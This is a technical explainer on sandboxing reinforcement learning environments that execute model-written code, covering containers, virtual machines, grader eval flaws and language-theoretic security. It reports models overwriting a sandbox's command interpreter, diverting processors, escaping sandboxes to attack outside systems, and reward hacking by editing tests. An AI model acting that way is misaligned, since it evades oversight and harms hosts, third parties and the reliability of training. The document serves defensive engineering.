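# Isolation boundaries for reinforcement learning environments that execute untrusted code

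## What a reinforcement learning environment executes, and what needs protecting

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a program, called the policy, that chooses actions. A second program, the environment, receives each action, updates its state, and returns an observation and a numerical reward. Each such exchange is a step, and a complete run, from the environment's reset to its end, is a rollout. After a batch of rollouts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that earned more reward more likely, and the next batch begins.

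Reinforcement learning environments differ in what an action can make a computer do. In the games and physics simulators used in early research, an action is little more than a number, and its effects stay inside the simulation. Developers now also train language models on tasks where an action is a command that a real machine runs, and that command can delete files or open a network connection. They therefore isolate the environment from everything else with a container, a virtual machine, or sometimes a separate computer. How strong this isolation boundary needs to be depends on what runs inside it and what would be lost if it failed.

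### Two loops

Cart Pole is a common first exercise. A free hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium, an open-source library of environments, gives the details on its *Cart Pole* page. The action space, or set of actions the environment accepts, contains 0 for a push left and 1 for a push right. The observation is four numbers giving the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The rollout ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The sample program in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide pushes at random and the pole falls over, while a trained policy uses the observation to choose better pushes.

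*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines a step formally. Given a state s and an action a, the environment draws the next state s′ from a transition function T(s, a), then returns an observation of s′ and a reward R(s, a, s′). In Cart Pole, T is a short mechanics calculation and R is the constant 1. A programmer wrote all the code for both before training began.

The coding task comes from *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model with 106 billion parameters. Each task consists of a written instruction, a recipe for the software the task needs, and a test script. Reset starts an isolated machine with the task's files on it. The policy acts only through shell commands, which are lines of text that the operating system's command interpreter carries out, for example to list a directory, edit a file, or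 compile or run a program. The observation is whatever the command printed, plus a code that indicates success or failure. After tens to hundreds of commands, the environment copies the tests onto the machine, runs them, and returns the only reward, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The two loops have the same formal structure. Chang and colleagues kept one Gymnasium-like interface for all their environments, and Gymnasium itself accepts strings of text as actions. The loops differ in the transition function, T. Cart Pole is a numeric simulator, in which fixed code uses the action as an operand. The coding task is a code-executing environment, in which the action a is a program that did not exist until the policy produced it, and T is the behaviour of an entire operating system when it runs a.

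### Four things that run

| What runs | Pole balancing | Coding task | What the policy can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | A function from four numbers to 0 or 1 | A language model on servers with graphics processors (GPUs) | Its own future, through the rollouts that training learns from |
| The environment's own code | The mechanics | A loop that extracts commands from the model's text, sends them to the machine and returns the output | The input; in the coding task, also any part that sits on the machine it commands |
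| Code that an action causes to run | Nothing further | Any program the machine can run | Everything: the policy picks or writes it |
| The reward computation | The constant 1 | A test script that runs the policy's program | In the coding task, the program under test and perhaps the tests |

People tend to overlook the second and fourth rows. In *Rufus-Air*, the loop runs outside the isolated machine, but a small helper program inside that machine receives and executes each command. A helper like that is exposed to the commands it executes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the platform on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs such environments, reports policies that tried to overwrite the command interpreter the platform's helper relied on.

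The reward computation is even easier to misjudge, because scoring sounds passive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a minimal reward function for coding tasks. It writes the candidate program and its tests into a temporary directory, starts Python's test runner on them with a three-second limit, and returns 1 or 0. The function has to run the program to check whether it is correct, and it does so on whatever machine computes the reward. The temporary directory gives no protection, because the program has all the permissions of the user who started the test runner. The book labels the function a teaching skeleton and calls for a hardened sandbox in production. If a team isolates the rollout but scores it on the training server, the untrusted code still runs where it can do the most damage.

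Chang and colleagues run the tests on the same isolated machine as the commands. This keeps the policy's program away from the trainer, but anything the policy altered earlier, including the test runner, is still altered when the tests start.

### Kernel, system call, container, virtual machine

The host is the machine and operating system on which environments run. The kernel is the core of that operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and the network. To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call.

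A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host. It has its own files, its own process list, and often its own network, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. A virtual machine behaves like a whole computer in software and boots its own kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly; Chang and colleagues use one per rollout. Application kernels such as gVisor fall between containers and virtual machines, handling most of a container's system calls before they reach the host. The documentation of Ray, a framework for spreading programs over many machines, recommends gVisor for running model-generated code.

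Engineers call any of these arrangements a sandbox. The word therefore says very little about how strong a particular one is.

### What needs protecting

Untrusted code can compromise the host, other rollouts, the training process, the model's weights, credentials, external systems, and the correctness of the reward.

A rollout that harms the host tends to harm the other rollouts too. Huang and colleagues recount a policy that ran grep over every file on the machine. The search read a special file that exposes information about the kernel's memory, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. If the command came from a container, the neighbouring containers were using the same kernel, and a single DeepSeek machine can hold up to 3,200 containers. Another policy ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform's record of the output grew to tens of gigabytes. Rollouts can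 also contaminate each other less visibly, through files that one leaves behind and the next one finds. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that starts each rollout in a fresh sandbox.

The training process holds the most expensive asset, the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. A program that could read the weights could copy them, and one with write access to the training process could change them or the incoming rewards. DeepSeek treats its GPU servers as trusted and its sandboxes as untrusted, and routes all traffic between the two through a single gateway. The hardware is also valuable. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the language model ROME, describes unrequested commands during training that diverted its processors to other uses and opened connections to outside machines.

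Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let one system use another. Anyone who steals one can use it from anywhere to do whatever it permits, so the damage extends beyond the isolation boundary. In Ray's sandboxes, the process that downloads a software image keeps the registry's credentials in its own memory, and the sandbox gets only the image's files.

Outside systems are everything a network connection can reach, from the developer's internal servers to strangers' websites. In July 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their sandboxes and attacked the live systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

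Unlike the other things that need protecting, the correctness of the reward can fail while every machine runs perfectly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. The policy gets two files, one containing an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the other containing the test. The training reward is 1 when the test reports success, so the policy can earn it by solving the puzzle, by editing the test so that it always succeeds, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. No boundary around the machine prevents these edits, because they happen inside it. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for generating coding environments, keeps the tests off the policy's machine until grading, which removes the most direct way to cheat.

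Rewards can also be too low. If a sandbox fails to start, the rollout gets a 0 that doesn't reflect the policy's actions. Chang and colleagues mark such rollouts as aborted and drop them before comparing rewards.

### Why a policy counts as untrusted

Untrusted code is code that nobody responsible for the machine has written or reviewed, whether or not it is malicious. A policy's commands are untrusted because the model writes them during the rollout and the machine runs them seconds later. People can't review them at this scale, since one unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. Huang and colleagues call the execution of agents untrustworthy, and several of their examples, including the grep crash, involve no attempt to damage anything.

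Even a policy that performs poorly needs to be isolated. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software, and even in its most stable run only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The logs still showed the model trying commands such as chattr, which can lock a file against changes or unlock it. Verma had cut the sandbox off from the network and concluded that the commands needed to be filtered as well.

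All this would apply to any unreviewed program. A policy has a further property, which is that training keeps changing it, in whatever direction the reward points. The arithmetic of one widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), shows how hard a rare success can push. GRPO runs the same task G times, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces that rollout. If k rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of

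√((G − k)(G − 1) / (kG)).

With 16 rollouts and 8 successes, each success gets an advantage of 0.97. A lone success gets 3.75. Chang and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation in one stage of their training because it amplified noise in the grading. Without it, a lone success still gets 0.94, compared with 0.5 for each of eight. The formula contains no term for how a rollout succeeded, so a genuine solution and a lucky accident with the test script get the same advantage.

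Training also gives rare accidents many chances to occur. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in all, or about 59,000 per run. If a policy stumbles on some trick once in 10,000 rollouts, the chance that it does so at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is over 99% for a run of that length. Once the trick earns reward, the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. In these runs, cheating became widespread earlier when there were more rollouts per task. Some policies that almost never cheated before training took it up quickly, while others that began with more cheating took longer. Checking a policy's behaviour before training therefore cannot settle how it will behave halfway through.

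Reinforcement learning can turn a rare accident into a habit, though it doesn't always. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models on worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. All the models then began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. The rate peaked at 80 to 90% in two models but stayed near zero throughout in Llama 3.1 8B, which is of similar size. These were small models in an environment with a deliberate loophole, so the percentages are a poor guide to other systems, but the mechanism does carry over.

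Damaging the host, for example by crashing it, rarely earns a reward, so training mostly does not reinforce such actions directly. But the reward in these tasks arrives once, at the end, and Verma points out that it cannot show which of the roughly ten turns in a rollout mattered. A reckless command in a rollout that goes on to pass its tests therefore gets the same credit as the command that fixed the bug.

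Developers can use training to discourage a policy from crashing its environment. DeepSeek counts a rollout that crashes its environment as a failure and reports the crash to the training system, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). This should make later versions of the policy cause fewer crashes, but it can't prevent the first ones, and it has no effect on damage that nobody detects.

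## Telling a numeric simulator from an environment that runs code

Training can push a policy towards any behaviour that earns reward, but the policy can harm a computer only through what the environment does with its actions. An environment is a numeric simulator if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Every action comes from a finite set or a bounded array of numbers, and the environment checks this before using it.
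2. The code that handles the action is fixed in advance, and for every allowed action it halts within a bounded amount of memory.
3. The action is only ever an operand, a value that the code calculates with or compares. It never serves as a command, a file path, a database query or a program.
4. The effects of the action stay in the simulated state, and leave it only as the observation and the reward.

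### What goes wrong without each condition

Gymnasium environments declare which actions they allow. Towers and colleagues list five basic kinds: arrays of real numbers, single integers, sequences of binary values, sequences of integers, and text. Declaring a set of actions doesn't block others. The library includes an automatic checker for new environments, but the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker* shows that it calls the step function only with actions sampled from the declared set, so an environment that mishandles every other action can still pass. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.wrappers.assert_out_of_bounds* shows a wrapper that rejects actions outside the set in PettingZoo, the same foundation's library for environments with several policies. The wrapper is a separate component, and it relies on Python's assert statement, which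 Python skips when started with the -O option.

If the environment uses an unchecked action as an index into a table of two forces, an action of 7 raises an error in Python, while −1 silently selects the last entry. In C, either one can read memory outside the table. Even a check can miss cases. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with the floating-point value NaN ("not a number") is false, so a check that rejects numbers below −2 or above 2 lets it through, while a check that accepts only numbers between −2 and 2 stops it. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues call this kind of mistake insufficient recognition, meaning that the checking code is unfit to validate what the rest of the program assumes.

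The requirement that the code halt rules out some actions even though they are valid numbers. Gymnasium's robot environments have a setting called frame_skip, the number of physics steps the simulator computes for each environment step. Developers normally set it to about 5. If the policy could set it to a billion, one action could occupy a processor for hours. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but a loop with a fixed count obviously does. A reviewer who can't see why the code halts should assume that it might not.

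The operand condition distinguishes environments that calculate with an action from those that interpret it. If a database query compares a customer number with 7, the 7 is an operand, but if the environment pastes the policy's text into the query, the text becomes part of a program in SQL, the query language. Developers often try to filter out dangerous text with regular expressions, which are simple search patterns. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues explain in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that this fails because SQL's grammar is too complex for such patterns to recognise. They add that SQL has been able to express any computation since it gained recursive queries, so no filter can validate it in full. They recommend defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for that part alone.

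An environment can accept text without running it as code. For example, a word game might accept exactly five lower-case letters and compare them with a hidden word. Its action set is finite, with 26⁵ (11,881,376) possible actions, and the game uses each action only as an operand.

Finally, some simulators have effects outside the simulation. An action of 0 or 1 might switch a real heater or place an order on a live exchange. This can do real damage even though the policy's code never runs, and a virtual machine wouldn't prevent it because the action is supposed to reach the heater or the exchange. A less obvious case is an environment that keeps its state in a file that other rollouts read.

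These failures call for different repairs. Developers can add a missing check and cap time and memory. Real equipment needs its own safety limits. But there is nothing to repair when the environment's purpose is to interpret what the policy writes, because it executes code by design.

### Following one action to its end

To apply the test, a reviewer can start at the policy's output and read every function that receives the action or a value computed from it, including logging and rendering functions. The reviewer then does the same for the reward, starting from the reward function's inputs. If either trace reaches an interpreter, the reviewer can stop, because the policy chooses what happens from there on.

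In Cart Pole, the policy's network produces a score for each of the two pushes, and the training program uses the scores to pick 0 or 1. The step function checks that the action is one of these and turns it into a force F of −10 or +10 newtons. F appears in one expression:

(F + m l ω² sin θ) / M

Here m is the pole's mass, l is half its length, ω is its angular velocity, θ is its angle and M is the combined mass of the cart and pole. The step function uses the result to calculate two accelerations, then uses those to update the four numbers of the state. The trace ends there, after a fixed amount of arithmetic, and the reward needs no separate trace because it is constant.

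In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a goal. Each action is seven numbers between −2 and 2, and a rollout lasts at most 100 steps, according to *Mujoco (gym)* in the documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel. The environment copies the seven numbers into an array called the control vector, and then the mj_step function in MuJoCo, a physics engine written in C, advances the simulated arm. The reward is also arithmetic, combining distances with a penalty for large actions.

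Two features of the robot environments would change this conclusion if the policy controlled them. One is MuJoCo's control callback, a function that a developer can install and that the engine runs whenever it needs a control signal. A policy that wrote this function would be running its own code inside the simulator's process. The other is the xml_file setting, which gives the path to a file that defines the robot, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. A developer usually chooses this file before training, but in a robot-design task the policy might choose the path or write the file. The action would then reach the host's file system and a much more complicated parser.

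When a language model uses a Python tool to answer a mathematics question, the environment extracts the code from the model's text and passes it to the Python interpreter. That is enough for a reviewer to conclude that the environment runs code, even if the reward only compares the final number with the right answer. In other environments, the policy can have no tools while the reward function runs its answer as a program. A reviewer who traces only the action, or only the reward, will misjudge one of these two kinds of environment.

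A shell command can't be traced to a final function, because the shell expands variables and wildcards and then starts other programs, which can start more. A command can also write a script and leave it running in the background after the step has returned its observation.

A check and the code behind it sometimes parse the same action differently. *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* (Bratus, Darley and colleagues, 2014) describes such a mismatch in Android phones, where a Java component verified the signature on a software package and a C++ component installed it. The two components parsed the same compressed archive differently, so a phone could install software that nobody had signed. An environment runs a similar risk if it checks an action as text and another component parses the text again. It is safer to convert the text to a number once, check the number, and pass only the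 number on.

### Why the amount of information is not the criterion

It is tempting to think that simple environments are safe because their actions carry too little information to hold a program. Cart Pole has 2 actions and at most 500 steps, so a rollout carries at most

500 × log₂ 2 = 500 bits,

or about 62 bytes. An Atari game with 18 joystick actions carries far more. Half an hour of play at 60 frames a second, with a decision every fourth frame, comes to 27,000 decisions and

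27,000 × log₂ 18 ≈ 112,600 bits,

or about 14 kilobytes. A Pusher rollout has 700 numbers of 32 bits each, which makes at most 2,800 bytes.

Even an action space with two values can encode a destructive program. The shell command `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory, has eight characters, or 64 bits in the usual encoding. A Cart Pole policy could spell it in 64 pushes, and could do so seven times in a full rollout. The command would not run, because the environment turns each push into a force and no component decodes the pushes as text. If a developer added a component that did so and passed the text to a shell, the environment would run code, although its action space would still be 0 and 1.

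An environment could accept a megabyte of text and return its word count without running any of the text. The distinction depends on whether anything will run the action as a program with authority over the host, meaning it can make the host do things such as open files, start programs or send network traffic.

### The objection that every input is a program

Researchers in language-theoretic security, who study software inputs as formal languages, reject the distinction between data and programs that the test seems to rely on. Bratus and colleagues write that "every input is in fact a program for its target". The input a program reads determines which states its memory and the processor pass through. For example, software that handles regular expressions turns an expression into a small machine with a fixed set of states, and each character of the text being matched moves the machine from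 one state to another. On this view, a push in Cart Pole is also an instruction, and the mechanics code is the machine that executes it.

The argument is persuasive because many things that look like passive data have great computing power. Programs compiled with recent versions of GCC, a widely used compiler, contain tables that describe how to recover from errors. Bratus and colleagues point out that a small virtual machine interprets these tables and that they can express any computation. The tables that x86 processors use to translate memory addresses can also express any computation. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) note in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that HTML5 and CSS3, which are used to write web pages, can together implement Rule 110, a row of cells with a simple update rule that can carry out any computation.

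Simulated worlds can also have this power. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and people have built working computers out of the patterns. A reinforcement learning environment could let the policy set cells on a large, fixed grid and then apply the rule once per step. This environment would meet all four conditions, but the policy could still write a program in it, limited only by the size of the grid.

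Attackers exploit computing power that nobody meant to provide, which they call a weird machine. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) defines the term precisely. A developer has an intended machine in mind, with a definite set of states, and writes software that imitates it on a real computer. Some of the computer's states correspond to intended states, and others occur briefly between them. All the rest are weird states. If an attacker gets the computer into a weird state, the software keeps applying its normal operations to memory that no longer means what the developer intended. Each further input then acts as an instruction to the weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks a security property of the intended one.

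Dullien illustrates this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who submits a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who sends n messages should have at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining someone else's secret. Dullien then assumes an unrealistically strong attacker who can pause the server at any moment and flip one bit of its main memory.

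One version of the server keeps its password-secret pairs in a linked list, where each record also holds the memory address of the next. The attacker stores some pairs, waits for the victim to store one, and flips a bit so that an address points one cell too far. The server now reads a record out of alignment and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker submits that secret, the server deletes the misaligned record, which overwrites the victim's password with a memory address that the attacker can predict. The attacker then submits that address as a password and receives the victim's secret.

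The other version stores the pairs in a plain, fixed-size array that contains no addresses. Dullien proves that an attacker who flips a bit in this version gains nothing they couldn't get without the flip by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. That is very few compared with 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

Neither version ran code that the attacker supplied. The linked-list version leaked the secret while executing only its own instructions, in an order its developer had allowed. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a simulator is secure just because it contains no interpreter.

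### Computing power and authority over the host

The objection shows that inputs can compute, but not that the computation can reach anything outside the simulator. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, separates the ability to compute from access to the rest of the system. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) compares it with native code. A native program on Linux can make roughly 340 different system calls to the kernel, while a WebAssembly program can make none and can only call functions that the host program supplies. If the host supplies no function for reading files, the program can't read files, whatever it computes.

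A computer built in the Game of Life environment is in the same position, with no supplied functions. It could search for prime numbers, but the only result would be a different pattern of cells. It could delete a file only if some other component read the pattern and acted on it, and the tracing procedure would find that component. An environment can also have authority with almost no computing power, as does the one whose single bit switches a heater.

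Dullien defines an exploit by whether it breaks a security property, which fits this separation. He prefers this definition to the common practice of showing that an attacker can perform any computation.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. It is sufficient to stop the program from calling any other program, a rule he called total isolation. Lampson considered this impractical, since useful programs need the operating system, and even innocent-looking requests to it can leak information. For example, a program can signal to another by opening and closing a file, which the other can detect by testing whether the file is in use.

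A computation inside a numeric simulator satisfies Lampson's rule of total isolation because it has no other programs to call. A shell command has to call other programs to be useful, so it can't satisfy that rule. Under Lampson's second rule, transitivity, any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. The boundary around a coding task must therefore enclose everything the policy's commands start, as well as the scoring.

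Lampson also described covert channels, which no rule about calls can close. A confined program can vary its load on the processor, and another program can measure the resulting change in speed. Simulators have this channel too, since a robot action that causes many collisions may take longer to compute, so some effects of an action always extend beyond the simulated state. This matters only if the policy has secret information to send and another program is measuring the timing, and neither is true of a policy that balances a pole.

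A shell environment runs the policy's program by design, from the first step of the first rollout, and no software update will remove that ability. A policy can take over a numeric simulator only if the simulator has an unintended defect, the allowed actions can reach it, and training finds the right sequence of actions.

Language-theoretic security can make such defects less likely, and its approach closely resembles the test. Bratus and colleagues recommend keeping inputs so simple that a program can verify their effects by examining the inputs. Sassaman and colleagues hold that "computational power is privilege" and that designers should grant as little of it as possible. They count fixed-length formats among the easiest to parse. Cart Pole's input language has only two words, each one symbol long, so a simpler one would be hard to design. As practical advice, the objection supports checked,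 bounded actions and code that provably halts.

### Simulators in memory-unsafe languages

The reply is weaker for simulators written in languages such as C and C++, which don't automatically stop a program from writing past the end of an array. The memory beyond the array may hold an address that determines which instruction the processor executes next. An action is meant to be only an operand, but a bug that allows such a write could make it a way to control the process and use its permissions. Python checks the index when a program reads from a list, but its numerical libraries are largely compiled C, so simulators that use them may have the same weakness.

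The risk depends on the simulator's design. It is lowest when the arrays have fixed sizes and the code never uses an action to calculate a memory address, a design similar to Dullien's array version. His proof covers only a toy computer and one flipped bit, so it suggests which designs are sturdier but doesn't prove that any real physics engine is safe. The risk is higher when the simulator creates and discards objects as the state changes. For example, a list of contacts between colliding bodies can grow and shrink as the robot moves, which gives the policy some influence over how the program uses memory. The risk is higher still when an action is a whole file in a complicated format.

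The absence of a known exploit is poor evidence of safety. Dullien recalls several cases in which many specialists wrongly thought attackers could not exploit a memory error, including one in the Apache web server and one involving random bit flips in hardware.

Still, a policy in a robot simulator is in a much worse position than Dullien's attacker. It can't flip a bit at will, so it would first have to corrupt memory using only bounded numbers. It sees only the observations, which normally contain no information about memory layout, and training reinforces the corruption only if the reward happens to rise.

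Policies are more likely to exploit errors in the simulated physics, where unrealistic movement can earn reward. The documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, lists a physics simulation that "has entered an invalid state" among the reasons for ending a rollout. Such an error can ruin the training result without affecting the host. Memory defects remain a risk, so developers can run the simulator under an unprivileged user account that holds no credentials, which limits what a compromised process could reach. This avoids the delay that an isolation boundary adds each time an action and its result pass through it.

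## Simple-looking environments that turn out to run code

A mathematics task can look as harmless as Cart Pole. The policy has no tools. It receives a problem and writes an answer, which a grader compares with the correct one. Whether the environment runs code depends on how the grader parses the answer, so a reviewer has to check the grader's code.

### Mathematics graders

Many math graders use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to convert the model's answer and the reference answer into mathematical objects and test whether they are equal. This lets them treat 0.5, 1/2 and `\frac{1}{2}` as the same number. According to SymPy's *Parsing*, the conversion function parse_expr splits the text into tokens, rewrites them as Python code and runs that code with eval, Python's built-in function for running text as code. For example, x + 1/2 becomes something like `Symbol('x') + Integer(1)/Integer(2)`.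 The page warns developers not to use parse_expr on "unsanitized input". SymPy gives the same warning for sympify, which many other SymPy functions call to convert their arguments, so a grader can run eval even if its own code never calls it directly.

A policy's answer is unsanitized input, so an environment with this grader fails the operand condition. The code may even run inside the training program.

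The mathematics grader in verl, ByteDance's open-source framework for reinforcement learning with language models, allowed code execution in every version up to 0.7.1, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026). The flaw was in a single branch of the grader, according to VulDB's *Submit #795257* (2026). When the reference answer was a matrix and the model's answer looked like a Python list, that branch passed the model's text to `eval`. Testing the grader only on problems with numerical answers would not have revealed the flaw.

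GitLab rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.6 out of 10, and the attack as difficult. The attack VulDB describes requires someone to plant instructions in the training data that lead the model to write malicious code as its answer. But even without an attacker, a policy can start making the grader do its calculations. Asked for 17 × 23, it can answer "17*23" and leave the multiplication to SymPy. Unless the grader also checks the form of the answer, this earns full reward, and training will then favour answers that leave more of the work to the grader.

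QWED, a tool that other software calls to verify the output of language models, had a more serious version of the problem. It passed users' expressions directly to parse_expr on its server, and anyone could sign up for an account, according to *CVE-2026-55585* (2026) in OSV, a public database of software flaws. OSV rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 5.1.2 as the fix.

Some developers keep eval and try to make it safe by removing Python's built-in functions, but code can recover them through the many ways Python lets programs inspect their own objects. *Warn that overriding __builtins__ for eval is not a security mechanism* (StanFromIreland, 2026) added a warning about this to Python's documentation. *Python Security*, a guide to the language's weak points, recommends running Python inside a sandbox rather than trying to build one within the language.

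It is simpler not to evaluate the answer as code. If every reference answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the grader can accept one to three digits and compare integers. For lists of numbers, Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)*, which documents an automatic check for eval, suggests Python's literal_eval. This function accepts plain values and can't look up a name or call a function. Even a fairly small input can still make it run out of memory or crash the process, so the grader needs a tight length limit and a separate process for parsing that can crash without stopping the grading.

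Answers with fractions, roots or symbols need a proper parser. Math-Verify, a library for grading mathematical answers, parses them with a fixed LaTeX grammar and builds a SymPy object from the result, according to its description on ecosyste.ms. SymPy also has two experimental grammar-based LaTeX parsers. Given the unfinished expression "x −", the older one silently returns x, while the newer one raises an error. The error is better for grading, because silently accepting a malformed answer can give it full reward. Reviewers should also check the code from parsing through the final comparison, since calling sympify on a string there would reintroduce eval.

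A grammar limits what an answer can mean, but not how long the comparison with the reference answer takes. The grader in *MathRubric*, from the verifiers library of environments for language models, uses Math-Verify and gives a reward of 0 if the comparison takes more than 5 seconds, with an absolute limit of 120 seconds. It runs comparisons in threads, which Python cannot kill from outside. A separate process is safer because the operating system can kill it and cap its memory. With a length limit, a grammar and a separate process, the mathematics task meets the conditions, as the five-letter word game does.

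### Unit tests, calculators, databases and menus

An environment that grades submitted code with unit tests cannot be turned into a simulator, because the tests have to run the program. The easiest measure is to give such environments the same isolation as a shell, away from the training server. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, treats the submitted code as potentially adversarial and builds and runs it under an unprivileged account. The grader in *Signed RL Environments* (2026) has its own container with no network, where the submitted program can access only itself and the Python interpreter. Even when the program is isolated, the grader still has to be protected from it.

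Graders needed this protection long before language models wrote the code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by random variation and selection. Several concern GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by running it. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a candidate's output matched target files on disk. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test handled missing files, it and all its competitors then received perfect scores. In another project, the researchers limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none. A grader must therefore also limit elapsed time.

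Asking a language model whether a program is correct may be an unreliable substitute for running it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) studied a related question, in which a language model judged whether a new test would catch a known wrong solution. Of 61 positive judgments that could be checked by running the test, 30 were wrong.

The shortest way to write a calculator tool in Python is a single call to `eval`, which gives the policy a Python interpreter. The policy's code then runs in the environment's own process during the rollout. A small parser that accepts only digits, parentheses and a few operators fixes this. Whether to allow exponentiation should be decided separately, because the seven-character expression `9**9**9` evaluates to a number with about 370 million digits. If the parser allows only whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication,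 an expression of n characters has a result of at most n digits, so limiting the input's length also limits the size of the result.

A developer who wants functions and variables as well could use Asteval, a library that interprets a restricted form of Python and blocks imports and new classes. Its developers claim only that it is safer than eval. They say in the documentation that they can't guarantee complete safety, and that nobody could if a user can find a way to crash Python itself. That risk is unnecessary for a calculator that only needs four operations.

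A database tool meets the operand condition only if the environment, rather than the policy, writes the query. Some database servers let an account with enough privileges read files or start other programs, so SQL written by the policy can reach well beyond the data. The easiest fix is to use fixed queries. If the task is meant to teach SQL, however, the policy has to write the queries, so the environment still counts as code-executing. Developers can still give each rollout a disposable copy of the data and an account without those privileges.

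A numbered menu can hide the fact that an environment runs code. Suppose the policy chooses 1 to list files, 2 to search for some text or 3 to run the project's tests. The environment checks the number, and its declared action space looks like Cart Pole's with an extra text field. For option 2, however, it has to build a command from whatever the policy typed. If it passes that command to a shell, the text can contain further commands. Avoiding the shell prevents this, but a program may still treat text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and the standard file-search program find has an option that starts other programs. Option 3 takes no text, but it can still run the policy's code if the policy could edit the project's files earlier in the rollout.

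The fix is to replace free-form arguments with a fixed set of choices. For example, the environment can number the files, let the policy ask for file 12 of 340, and read that file with its own code. If the task needs real commands, the environment still needs isolation, even if it restricts which commands the policy can use. *Antares* (2026), which describes models trained to locate security flaws in software, limits the policy to commands that navigate and read files. The rollouts still run in an isolated container workspace with no network access, and the environment cuts each command's output to 2,000 characters.

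### Description files and small languages

Some simulators let the policy design a game level or a robot before the simulation begins. The simulator then parses a file the policy wrote, and the file format determines what that file can do. If the level format is a Python script, loading the level runs the policy's code. A purely descriptive format isn't designed to run code, but the file may name other files for the simulator to load, and a complicated parser may still have memory errors.

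Both problems mostly disappear if the policy submits numbers and the developer's own code writes the file. A level of 20 by 20 squares with eight kinds of square can be an array of 400 integers from 0 to 7. A robot can be a list of limb lengths and masses with fixed limits. This limits design freedom somewhat, though often less than one would expect, since the array still allows 8⁴⁰⁰ different levels.

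Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated soft robots in which the simulator used smaller time steps for robots with more cells. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells, and the time steps became so coarse that the robots sank into the ground between steps. The force that pushed them back out also moved them along. A policy that designs a body in such a simulator controls both the accuracy of the physics and the computing time, so the environment should set a minimum and a maximum body size.

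A small language made for one environment is harder to classify. Suppose the policy writes "repeat 4 (forward, turn left)" and an interpreter moves a simulated robot accordingly. The action is a program, so the environment fails the operand condition if the condition is read literally. But if the language contains only operations on the simulated robot, the program has no authority over the host, just as a computer built in the Game of Life has none. The environment can then count as a simulator, as long as the interpreter also limits the program's time and memory.

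Those limits must apply to the whole program. Capping each loop at 1,000 repetitions is not enough, since three nested loops can still run their contents a billion times. The interpreter should count every instruction and stop at a fixed total. It should also be a separate interpreter with its own short list of operations. A cut-down version of Python starts with everything Python can do, so the developer has to find and remove each dangerous feature, a difficulty that Asteval's developers acknowledge. The classification changes when someone adds an operation that saves a file or fetches a web page.

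### Emulators and exploits that stay inside the game

An emulator is a program that imitates a games console, including its processor and memory, so that old games run on a modern computer. Players have made some consoles run new code through button presses alone, by using bugs in a game to write instructions into the console's memory. A policy could in principle do the same. The new instructions exist only as values in an array that represents the console's memory, and the emulator carries them out by changing other simulated values. Their effects therefore stay inside the emulated console unless the emulator has a memory error of its own or offers a function that reaches the host. The easiest precaution is to switch off features the training doesn't need, such as scripting, network play and saving to disk.

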